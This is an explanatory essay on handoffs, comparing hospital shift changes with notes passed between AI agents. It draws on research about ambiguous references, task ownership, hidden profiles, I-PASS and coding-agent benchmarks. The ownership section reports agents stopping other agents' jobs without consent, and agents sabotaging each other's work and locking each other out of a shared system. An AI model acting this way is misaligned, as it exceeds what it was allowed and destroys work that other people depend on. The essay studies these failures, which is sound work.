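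Ambiguous pronouns can cause confusion about who is responsible for a task, as well as about facts. If a note reads "Dr Osei spoke to the surgeon, and she will call the family", the surgeon may think Dr Osei is making the call while Dr Osei expects the surgeon to do it.

A bed number refers to whichever patient is in the bed, so its meaning changes when patients move. "Bed 12 needs potassium before breakfast" becomes dangerous if someone else is in bed 12 by morning. The Joint Commission requires staff to identify patients by at least two details, such as name and date of birth, and does not accept the room number as one of them.

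Even real names may be too similar. Many hospitals used to register newborns as "Babyboy" or "Babygirl" plus a surname, so a ward's list could include several nearly identical names. Jason Adelman and colleagues (2015) studied a switch to names that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl". Orders that a doctor cancelled within minutes and then placed for another patient fell by 36%. Such orders were probably entered for the wrong baby at first. The study compared orders before and after the switch, so other changes on the wards may have contributed, but the result suggests that clearer identifiers help even when staff are trying to be careful.

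### "The updated table"

Among agents, referential drift made up a little over a quarter of the errors in the AgentAsk audit. Lin and colleagues trace it to pronouns, variable names and record keys. The invented examples below show how this can happen.

| In the note | What the sender means | What the receiver may understand | A clearer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | The price before tax | The price after tax | `total_before_tax` |
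| "Customer 1042" | The customer with account number 1042 | The customer in row 1042 of the table | `account_id = 1042` |
| "The latest report" | The newest version when the sender wrote the note | The newest version now | The file's path and version number |
| "It broke after the update, so roll it back" | Undo the update | Restore an older copy of whatever broke | "Undo update 7.3" |

A row number has the same weakness as a bed number, because sorting the table puts another customer in row 1042.

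Suppose a company has a file called `orders.csv` with 10,000 rows, each recording a $50 order, and 400 of the rows are duplicates. One agent removes the duplicates, saves the result as `orders_clean.csv`, and writes a note for the agent that will calculate the revenue: "Use the updated table." At that moment the folder contains only one updated table, so the note is clear.

An hour later, another agent opens the original file, adds a column showing each customer's region, and saves the result as `orders_regions.csv`. The agent that calculates revenue then finds two updated tables and picks the more recent one. That table has all the columns the agent needs, so the program runs without an error. The agent reports $500,000 instead of $480,000.

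Every agent here acted reasonably, and every file contains what its author intended. The arithmetic is also correct, so the mistake becomes visible only when someone asks which table the first agent meant.

Writing `orders_clean.csv` in the note would have prevented this error, but someone could later save a different table under the same name. To guard against that, the note can include a version number or a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. If the file changes, its fingerprint will no longer match the one in the note, so the receiver can detect the change. A better note might read: "Use `orders_clean.csv`, version 3. It has 9,600 rows, and I removed 400 duplicate orders."

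The description still matters because a version number identifies a file without showing whether it is the right one for the job. If the first agent named the wrong file by accident, the receiver could catch the mistake from the row count and the mention of duplicates.

Clark and Brennan think that people in conversation try to keep their combined effort as low as possible, which helps to explain why people don't refer to documents by version number when they talk. Agents have less reason to avoid version numbers. In Zeng's relay chains, a strong model copied names, dates and codes almost perfectly, so passing on an exact identifier should take an agent little more effort than writing "the updated table".

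### Whether models agree on names and notice what others lack

Language models can settle on shared names if they get feedback. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). In each round, two agents from a larger group each picked a name from a list and received a reward if the names matched. Although each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, whole groups came to use a single name without anyone coordinating them.

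The agents in this game found out at once whether their names matched, but the writer of a handoff note usually gets no such signal. A new agent would also have to learn the name the group had agreed on from scratch, because that agreement exists only in the other agents' contexts.

Models have shortened their descriptions less than people do as a conversation goes on. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested several models on a picture-matching game in 2024. Some understood a partner's increasingly short descriptions, but they generally didn't shorten their own without strong prompting. In 2025, Hua and colleagues reported that further training on examples of shortening made models much better at it. These models are several generations old, so current ones may behave differently.

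A model that keeps using long descriptions may have an advantage in handoffs, since a newcomer can understand them. Training models to communicate more efficiently with a familiar partner could make their notes worse for an unfamiliar one, unless they also learn to tell which kind of partner they are writing for. The experiments did not test this.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test of whether agents recognise what others don't know. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these pointed to the right option when combined. An agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models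 did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

To succeed, an agent had to realise that the others lacked its information, and the others had to take that information seriously. The scores don't show which of these steps failed. People make the same mistake in groups, where they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that stronger models can largely overcome it, at least while the agents can still talk to each other.

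### What copies of the same model have in common

Copies of the same model learned the same vocabulary and tend to interpret words in the same way, which gives them something like an extreme form of communal common ground. They can still misunderstand each other, because that common ground doesn't include what each copy has just done.

In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could create and name a branch, which is a separate line of changes to the shared code. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop", so the same name referred to 18 different pieces of work.

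In the tangram game, two people succeed by using the same name for the same shape. The 18 agents thought alike, so they used the same branch name for 18 different things. Thinking alike would help them in a game where everyone wins by choosing the same word without talking, but a branch name should distinguish one agent's work from everyone else's.

Similar habits can also make later references ambiguous. In another Anthropic experiment, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on what to write about, and several chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If an editor asked for changes using only that title, an agent could easily revise the wrong story.

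Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that this depends on how willing the agents are to cooperate. For names, a simpler solution is for the surrounding software to assign each agent a unique number and add it to every branch. Asking each agent to choose a distinctive name might not work, because copies may have the same idea of what is distinctive.

The human finding about missing personal common ground carries over well to agents as an explanation. A night nurse and a fresh agent can both misread an ordinary phrase because they weren't there when it acquired its meaning. Stable identifiers should help both because understanding them doesn't depend on having been there. The evidence for that remedy is stronger for people, because of the findings on newborns' names. It would be easy to test the remedy directly with agents by giving them notes that differ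 only in whether they name the exact file.

It is less clear whether agents share the sender's overconfidence. In Kruger's explanation, people hear their own tone of voice as they read, which may have no equivalent in a language model. But an agent writes its note with its whole context available, so the intended meaning of "the updated table" may be just as obvious to it as to a human sender. Researchers could test this by asking the agent to predict how a fresh copy will interpret each phrase, then asking the copy, much as Chang and colleagues did with the interns.

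The disadvantage of overhearers may carry over least to AI agents, because an agent that has read the whole history may have seen how "the drain" came to mean the one on the left. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) does apply the idea to models that learn from recorded conversations, in which they never take part. But Liu's two strongest models did no worse when a fresh agent took over with the full record, though that record contained screens and actions rather than a conversation full of private names.

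## Who owns the work, and who is able to do it

A receiver can understand every word of a note and still be unable to act on it. Suppose the night nurse knows that the left drain keeps clogging. If only a doctor may flush it, the nurse can't clear it. The nurse may also assume that the day team has already called a doctor, while the day team expects the nurse to call. A surgeon on another ward may know why the drain clogs, but nobody on duty knows to ask that surgeon.

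These are all role mismatches, but their causes differ. The nurse isn't allowed to flush the drain, nobody is responsible for the phone call, and the group doesn't know who has the explanation. Letting nurses flush drains would solve the first problem but wouldn't settle who should have phoned.

In the AgentAsk audit, capability gaps were the rarest type of error between agents. This result may understate role mismatch, because the annotators labelled messages, and a task that nobody takes on may not produce a faulty message.

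### When the receiver lacks the skill, tools or permission

Hospitals can move staff around because a job title is a good guide to what its holder can do. In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) describe earlier research on fire crews, film crews and trauma units, where near strangers work together by relying on each other's roles. A junior doctor they interviewed thought that work would continue when someone new stepped into a clearly defined role, provided that person knew what they were doing. In a hospital, years of training and a licence make it likely that they do.

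Builders of agent teams often assign roles with a role prompt, a sentence such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer". The prompt adds to the model's context but doesn't change its parameters, which store the knowledge from its training. It can change what the model focuses on and how it writes, so it may help the model use a tax rule that it has learned but would not otherwise apply. It can't supply a rule the model never learned, though the answer may still sound like a lawyer's.

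Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested 162 such roles on 2,410 factual questions in 2024 and found that adding a role generally did not make models more accurate. Those models are now old, and factual questions are only one kind of work. But the result matters for research on agent teams. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports that most studies that give agents different expertise do so by giving copies of one model different role prompts.

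Anthropic tried assigned roles on a larger job. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. One version of the instructions was simply to form teams and work together. Another listed the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive, and the others were to take assignments from it.

The instructions made little difference. All three versions led to bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for human players. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games, which the title of artistic director doesn't improve. The result is only weak evidence against roles in general, because a modest benefit from better organisation is hard to see when every game is bad, and Anthropic doesn't give separate figures for the three versions.

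The choice of model had a clearer effect. Groups of 80 agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them, while groups using newer models completed most of theirs.

A builder can create real differences between agents, even between copies of the same model:

| What the builder adds | What the agent gains | How a handoff can still fail |
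|---|---|---|
| A role prompt | A focus and a style | The sender expects knowledge that the title suggests but the model lacks |
| A tool | The ability to do something, such as run a program | The note asks for a test that the receiver can't run |
| A permission | The authority to act | The receiver knows the right action but the system refuses it |
| Private information | Knowledge that other agents don't have | Nobody knows to ask for it |
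| A different model | Different skills and knowledge | The sender overestimates what the receiver can do |

Suppose two copies of a model handle refunds for a shop. One can read the order history, and the other can send payments. If the first agent tells the second to "refund this customer if the order arrived late", the second can't check the delivery date, whatever role its prompt assigns. The first agent has to include the date or decide itself.

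Agents can also come to differ through their work. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents received identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Nobody had given them titles, but after some hours one agent was better placed than another to take on a certain task.

Good management only partly makes up for missing skill. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, putting a stronger model in charge of weaker ones helped the team cover more of its tasks, but the team still performed far worse than one made up entirely of strong models.

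The need to match work to ability therefore carries over to agents, but the human habit of trusting a job title does not. Part of the remedy is simpler for agents, because software can compare the tools and permissions a task requires with those the receiver has, and block the transfer if any are missing. Checking skill is harder because there is no such list of a model's knowledge.

### When nobody owns the task, or several workers do

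In *Organizational Stress* (1964), Robert Kahn and colleagues at the University of Michigan described "role ambiguity", a lack of clear information about what a job requires and how to do it. They linked it to tension and dissatisfaction at work. Its effect on performance seems modest. Travis Tubré and Judith Collins pooled the available studies in 2000 and estimated a correlation of −0.21 between role ambiguity and job performance, which means differences in ambiguity account for roughly 4% of the differences in performance.

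These studies measure how clear people find their jobs in general. Someone with a clear job can still be unsure who should follow up on one blood test, so the small correlation doesn't measure how much harm an unclear handoff does.

In 2009, Leora Horwitz and colleagues surveyed staff at an American teaching hospital about transfers of patients from the emergency department to a ward. Of the 139 who replied, 40 reported that a patient of theirs had suffered harm or a near miss after a transfer. The causes they described included unclear responsibility for follow-up, crowding, missing information and heavy workloads.

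Some of these patients had been admitted to a ward but were still waiting in the emergency department for a bed. A ward doctor may be formally responsible for such a patient while the emergency doctors are nearby. If a worrying test result arrives during the wait, each side can reasonably expect the other to act. The survey doesn't show how often this happens, because it relied on memory and only about half of the staff replied.

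A task can also go undone because too many people could do it. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another student seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Valentine and Edmondson studied a hospital that tried to solve this problem in its emergency department. Staff used to leave each patient's chart on a counter, where any free nurse could pick it up, then any free junior doctor, then any senior one. This kept everyone busy, but the people treating a patient often did not know who else was involved, and nobody was responsible for the patient's overall progress.

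The hospital then divided the department into four "pods". Each pod had one senior doctor, one or two junior doctors and usually three nurses, and received every fourth patient. Whoever was working in a pod owned its patients. One senior doctor said, "You cannot hide from the pod." This ownership held even though a pod's staff could change completely within five hours.

Before the change, patients spent about eight hours in the department. Afterwards they spent about three hours less, allowing for existing trends. Each staff member also worked with about 13 colleagues a day instead of 17, and in the statistical analysis this accounted for 38% of the improvement. The available measures of care quality did not change significantly.

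Clear ownership was probably only one of the reasons. The hospital also standardised its procedures, added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long, and trained everyone in the new system. It had been performing unusually badly, so it had a lot of room to improve. The pods also made nurses less willing to help patients from other pods.

Valentine (2018), in *When Equity Seems Unfair*, later compared temporary teams in four emergency departments and found good coordination in only two. So putting people in a group and giving them joint responsibility doesn't reliably produce teamwork. Valentine argues that teamwork also depends on whether staff believe the people in charge can treat them fairly.

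### Agents with a shared budget and no owner

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when nobody owns a decision that affects every agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent to run their computing jobs overnight. The jobs shared a budget that was too small to run them all. In one example, they needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process) and the budget was 100 million. Some jobs mattered much more than others, so the best plan was to drop the less important ones.

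A single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per researcher achieved 30% and 12%, although the agents could message each other. Many agents did nothing, especially in large teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the result, by between 13 and 57 percentage points, even when the lead could only give advice and the other agents kept control of their jobs. But the lead also had different instructions. It was told to treat all the jobs as one portfolio and to decide early, whereas the other agents had started with only their own researcher's request.

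Another setting separates the title from the instructions. Four agents each had to repair a piece of software and get it into a release before a deadline. In the hardest version they shared one testing machine, which had time for only three of the four repairs:

| Team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lead | 65% | 55% |
| A lead without further guidance | 38% | 44% |
| No lead, but every agent knows the priority order | 97% | 67% |
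| No lead, and every agent also knows to drop the last repair | 83% | 95% |
| A lead, the priority order, and the last repair dropped | 95% | 96% |

The percentages are the share of the best possible value that the team delivered. Adding a lead without guidance made results worse, and a good rule improved them even without a lead. Several versions ran five times or fewer, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that appointing an owner helps mainly when the owner has a sound basis for deciding.

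In a third setting, agents placed a group order or booking for several people. Letting only a lead agent complete it helped no more than trying again, because the agent that paid often had not yet read a message with someone's request. When the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46% when they were rerun without this change.

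The fourth setting most closely resembles the gap between emergency department and ward. Agents tried to get urgent patients appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine visit. In the harder cases, the facts about a patient came in over several calls. In 57% of the harder cases that Opus 5 teams missed, the agent dealing with the patient had all the facts but still didn't book the visit in time. Opus 5's agents often chose a later day, while Sonnet 5's suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

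These agents had the information and the permission to act. They were then given new instructions not to pass urgent patients on to an alternative, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. A nurse who refers a patient elsewhere can likewise feel the matter is dealt with when nobody has taken it on.

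Agents also interfered with work they didn't own. In the shared-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, probably because it at least reduced total demand. A builder who measures only the group's result could therefore reward agents for taking over work that isn't theirs.

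Anthropic created a more extreme conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the others. Each agent had good reason to think the job was its own. They sabotaged each other's work, and some locked the others out of the system. The agents reached a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with the oldest models ended by force or without a resolution. Better judgement helped, but whoever gave the instructions could have prevented the conflict by assigning the program to one agent.

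Owners don't reliably emerge on their own either. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes 707 runs in which agents shared a forum and had no assigned roles. One agent gave most of the instructions to named teammates throughout the run in only five of them. One of those five ranked fourth among ten comparable runs, so a leader that emerges is not necessarily an advantage.

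Missing ownership describes failures in agent teams fairly well, and naming an owner can help both people and agents. It is less clear that the cause is the same. Darley and Latané's students were counting on others to act, and nobody has shown that silent agents are doing that. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents based on a model called Muse made queries 48% of the time in teams of two and 18% in teams of ten. But Muse also followed the required format less often in larger teams, so the task may just have been harder for it. Agents based on another model, Sol, still made queries 96% of the time in teams of ten.

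The experiments by Paliskara and colleagues also differ from an ordinary handoff because their agents served people with competing wishes. A sender and receiver usually want the same result, which should make ownership easier to settle. The sender only has to say in the note who is responsible from now on, and what that person or agent should do if they can't finish. If the sender leaves a safety condition for someone else to check, the note should also say who will check it and what they should do if they can't.

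### What the theory behind AgentAsk's rules measured

Lin and colleagues cite one work by Jody Hoffer Gittell and another by Anita Woolley and colleagues for the theory of collaboration behind their rules for checking and repairing messages. Neither work tested the rules.

*Relational coordination* (Gittell, 2006) presents a theory, built from field research, that shared goals, mutual respect and knowing how everyone's tasks fit together encourage frequent, accurate communication, which in turn strengthens all three. For example, staff who respect each other are more likely to report a problem early, and early reports build respect.

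Gittell measured this by surveying staff on how well other groups communicated and worked with them. One study covered a year of flight departures at nine sites of four US airlines, according to Brandeis University's *Relational Coordination as a Framework for Performance Improvement and Positive Change*. Another covered surgical patients at nine hospitals. In both studies, sites with better relational coordination tended to have better results, such as quicker departures and shorter hospital stays.

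These comparisons are between whole workplaces. A well-run airport may have both friendlier staff and faster departures for some third reason, which is hard to rule out with nine sites. Gittell also did not compare checked messages with unchecked ones. The theory is in slight tension with the rule to step in only when needed, because it counts frequent communication as a strength.

Woolley and colleagues (2010) studied 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated, and groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. The researchers called this general ability collective intelligence. It had little to do with the members' individual intelligence. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if no one person did most of the talking.

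Other researchers have disputed whether collective intelligence is a single ability. Even if it is, the finding would not support AgentAsk's rules. The members of each group worked together throughout, so nobody had to take over work from someone who had left. If equal turns at talking matter, that supports letting everyone speak rather than sending one short question when a message looks faulty.

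The rules may still be good, since checking a message for missing details makes sense without any theory of collaboration. Gittell's work is more relevant to whether people feel able to raise a problem. On a ward, that depends on status and respect, and a nurse whom a surgeon has ignored before may hesitate to speak up, but a new copy of a model has no such history.

### When nobody knows who knows what

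The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of "transactive memory" in the 1980s. In a couple, one person may remember birthdays and the other the car's service history. Neither has to know everything, as long as each knows what to ask the other. Members of a work team likewise know different things and have a rough idea of who knows what.

In 1991, Wegner and colleagues gave 59 dating couples a memory task, pairing some people with their own partner and others with a stranger. When nobody told the pairs how to divide the task, couples remembered more between them than strangers did. When the researchers told each person which topics to remember, the strangers did better than the couples. The couples apparently already had a division of labour, and the assigned one interfered with it.

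Two fresh agents are more like Wegner's strangers, since they have no shared habits about who keeps track of what. Assigning topics should help them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's game experiment. Each person in Wegner's pairs had specific facts to remember, while a role such as play tester doesn't by itself give an agent facts that the others lack.

People don't always need to work together to build such a directory. In a 2000 study, Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky had groups assemble radios. Groups that had trained together did better than groups whose members had trained separately, but the separately trained groups did about as well when their members received written information about each other's skills. This is encouraging for handoffs, because a sender can write down who knows what for a receiver who has never met the team.

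Groups can still fail to use what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in 1985 with a task now called a hidden profile. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member had only part of it. The facts they all shared made another candidate look better, while the best candidate's strengths were divided among the members. Only about 18% of these groups chose correctly, even though they could have pieced together all the information by talking.

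The effect has held up well. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already had than on facts only some members had.

Li, Naito and Shirado gave people and agents the same tasks in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one task, a group of four must choose where to take people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like a poor choice.

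One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together, these rule out the tunnel, leaving the road up to North Hill. No member's own fact rules out either route, so it may not seem worth mentioning.

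| Share of correct choices in three such tasks | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

For people, discussion closed 54% of the gap between 12.5% and 60.4%, while for the agents it closed 31% of the gap. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

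The agents could combine the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups chose correctly 3.7% of the time in a normal discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to reveal all its information at the start. A less drastic procedure raised the result to 80%. Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting. Just asking agents to share everything was less effective, with 47% correct in a separate test on three tasks.

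These models are now old, but the problem persists. Anthropic also used hidden profiles to test whether agents recognise what others don't know, and only the groups based on Mythos 5 did well.

Hidden profiles also appear in work based on real documents. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) started with contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. For each question, they identified the smallest set of facts enough to answer it. Success fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points when they divided these facts among several agents instead of giving them all to one. It fell by another 19.9 points when each agent had to find its facts in a longer document.

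The second loss shows why a directory may not be enough. A receiver learns whom to ask from the entry "Agent B has the contract", but B may not know that a clause on page 40 decides the matter. The receiver has to ask a specific question, or tell B enough about the decision for B to recognise the clause.

A group that knows who its expert is may not listen to them, either. Pappu and colleagues had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and gave one agent in each team the coastguard's expert advice. The teams' errors were 56% larger than the expert's when the agents weren't told who the expert was, and 59% larger when they were told. The other agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Human teams have generally matched their best member in such tasks once they know who it is.

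The agents in that test were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are several generations old. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger models on exam questions and reported that teams fell short of their experts by up to 41%. That figure compares teams that did not know who their expert was with an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer. Teams that knew which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five exams, scoring 36% against 29% on the hardest. But in real work nobody knows in advance which agent will be right about each question.

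The failure to pool knowledge clearly carries over from people to agents, and so does one remedy, making everyone state what only they know. A single handoff from one sender to one receiver avoids much of the problem, because there is no group discussion for shared facts to dominate. The problem returns when a receiver has to combine notes from several senders, as when a ward receives a patient from a surgeon, an anaesthetist and an emergency doctor. If all three repeat that the operation went well and each leaves out one slightly odd reading, the ward can't discover that the readings are related.

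When agents are copies of the same model, they share general knowledge, so a directory of who knows what only needs to list what differs, such as which agent has read which files, run which tests or spoken to which customer. The surrounding software can record this as it happens, whereas people have to learn it about each other. A nurse on a first night shift, for example, may not know that the surgeon who placed a patient's drain is two floors up.

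## Standard formats for the handoff note

A nurse on a first night shift doesn't yet know which details matter on that ward, and a tired day nurse may forget to mention some of them. Many hospitals therefore give staff a fixed list of headings to cover for each patient. Some designers of agent systems now do the same for the notes their agents write.

### I-PASS and SBAR

The name I-PASS stands for five headings. This is how a day nurse might use them for an invented patient with a fever and a clogged drain:

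| Heading | Handoff |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Ms Amari is a "watcher", which means stable for now but at risk of getting worse. |
| Patient summary | She is 64 and had bowel surgery yesterday. She has had a temperature of 38.1 °C since four o'clock, and her left drain has clogged twice. |
| Action list | Look up the blood result at ten. Check the left drain every hour. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The fever may be an infection, but we don't know yet. If it goes above 38.5 °C, call Dr Osei, the surgeon on call. |
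| Synthesis by receiver | The night nurse repeats the main points and asks questions. |

Severity comes first so that a receiver with thirty patients knows whom to see first. The action list covers what the night nurse should do regardless, and the contingency plans cover what to do if something happens. The last heading is a check on the other four, and how useful it is depends on what the receiver says.

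SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) works well for a phone call. If the fever rises, the night nurse can tell Dr Osei that Ms Amari's temperature is 38.7 °C, that she had bowel surgery yesterday, that this looks like an infection, and that someone should see her now. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes SBAR as the dominant format of its kind among physicians. But SBAR has no heading for what to do if things change later, so it suits asking for help better than handing over a patient for the night.

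### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014). The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals, before and after the junior doctors on the children's wards began using I-PASS.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
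| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors, many of which do no harm, fell by 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning avoidable harm from medical care, fell by 30%. Written and spoken handoffs also covered more of the key information, yet spoken handoffs took almost the same time, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before.

Non-preventable events changed little, whereas they would probably have fallen too if the patients in the second period had simply been less ill. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so something else that makes doctors more careful, such as a new computer system, could have contributed. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals.

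Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, the five headings may not account for all of it. The hospitals also trained the doctors in communication, taught senior doctors to observe handoffs, and ran a campaign to keep the programme going. A junior doctor who knows that a senior colleague is listening may give a better handoff in any format. To find out what the headings added, researchers would need to compare the programme with and without them.

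### What later studies add

Randomised trials of handoff formats would help, but few exist. Smeulers and colleagues found no eligible trials of nursing handoff styles for their 2014 Cochrane review. In 2018, Müller and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of SBAR and found moderate evidence that it made patients safer, especially when staff used it on the phone.

*The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes* (Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of the format from that of the training, though without randomising. The researchers observed 120 handoffs during operations at two Iranian hospitals, half of them before any training. After the training, staff did some handoffs in their usual way and others with a checklist on the operating room wall.

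Staff who pass instruments to the surgeon left out 18% of the required information before the training, 15% after it and 12% with the checklist. For staff who work outside the sterile area, the figures were 17%, 17% and 14%. The checklist therefore seems to have reduced omissions beyond any effect of the training. But only 40 people took part, the researcher was in the room, and the study didn't measure harm to patients.

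Better notes don't necessarily lead to measurable improvements in patients' health. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, adapted I-PASS for orthopaedic surgery at two American trauma centres. They added plans for antibiotics and blood thinners because staff said handoffs often left these unclear. Eighteen months later, eight of nine elements appeared in the notes more often than before, but rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium had not changed significantly.

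The study was probably too small to settle the matter. It compared 1,012 patients before the change with 972 after it. If the new format had reduced preventable adverse events from 4.7% to 3.3% of patients, as large a fall as Starmer and colleagues found, a study of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of a statistically significant result. Readmissions also depend on many things besides handoffs, and Stenquist and colleagues did not have the resources for the daily review of patient records that the larger study used to find errors. They checked whether the notes contained each element, but not whether it was correct.

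Hospitals also struggle to keep a format in use. Tufts, Damron and Flesher (2020), in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, studied children's doctors whose use of I-PASS had slipped since its launch. After the department introduced a new handoff tool, the handoffs contained 47% of the elements. Retraining raised this to 67%, still well below the level after the launch. Doctors stated the severity of the illness in only 13% of handoffs, both before and after retraining. Even so, every doctor who answered a survey thought the tool had improved handoffs. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, suggests that short daily reminders and visible support from senior doctors help keep people using the format.

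### Whether one format suits every handoff

In a 2010 review of the literature on hospital handoffs, Michael Cohen and Brian Hilligoss argued that handoffs differ too much for one standard format to suit them all. A surgeon handing over a patient in crisis needs to convey different information from a ward doctor handing over twenty stable patients, and a form that suits the surgeon may make the ward doctor fill in too many routine entries.

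*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar complaint from doctors at a large hospital in Atlanta, which had introduced the I-PASS headings in its electronic records but not the full programme. Doctors used the form 45% of the time during the pilot and stopped when the pilot ended. In interviews, they said that filling it in for every patient was a lot of work for little benefit, partly because they suspected that the night staff didn't read it. They preferred to send a chat message about the patients who worried them.

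The same doctors still wanted a standard. One said that handoffs varied so much from person to person that "unless we standardize the whole process, it's very difficult to expect anything" from them. They suggested written handoffs only for patients who might get worse or needed follow-up. Their suggestion is a reasonable reply to Cohen and Hilligoss, since hospitals can standardise the headings without requiring the same amount of text for every patient. Stenquist and colleagues found that their template worked well for stable patients who didn't need a long conversation.

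But a shorter note for stable patients is safe only if the sender correctly judges who is stable. In the orthopaedic study, staff classed just 1.6% of patients as watchers, which the researchers thought was probably too few. Writing "stable" may therefore be better than writing nothing, because it shows the receiver that somebody has considered the question.

### Coding agents that take over unfinished work

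Researchers can repeat the same agent handoff with a different note, which is very difficult to do in hospitals. KC and Budathoki (2026) did this in *Handoff Debt* with 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests to check the solution. They picked tasks that would take a person 15 minutes to four hours.

An agent based on the model Qwen3.6-27B started each task. KC and Budathoki stopped it at up to three points: after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. This gave 181 interruption points. At each one they froze the files, and a new agent took over with one of four kinds of handoff:

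- The repository only, meaning the program files as the sender left them.
- The raw trace, a complete record of the sender's actions and their results.
- A free summary in ordinary prose.
- A structured note with fixed fields, such as changed files, latest test result, remaining uncertainty and recommended next action. Software filled in some of these fields from the logs, and the sender's model wrote the others.

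All receivers had the files and the original request. They were told to treat any notes as history, not as truth, and to check important claims. Three models served as receivers, across 2,172 runs in all. KC and Budathoki measured effort in events, which are the agent's actions and the results its tools return.

| Handoff | Qwen: solved | Qwen: median events | Gemma: solved | Gemma: median events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: median events |
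|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

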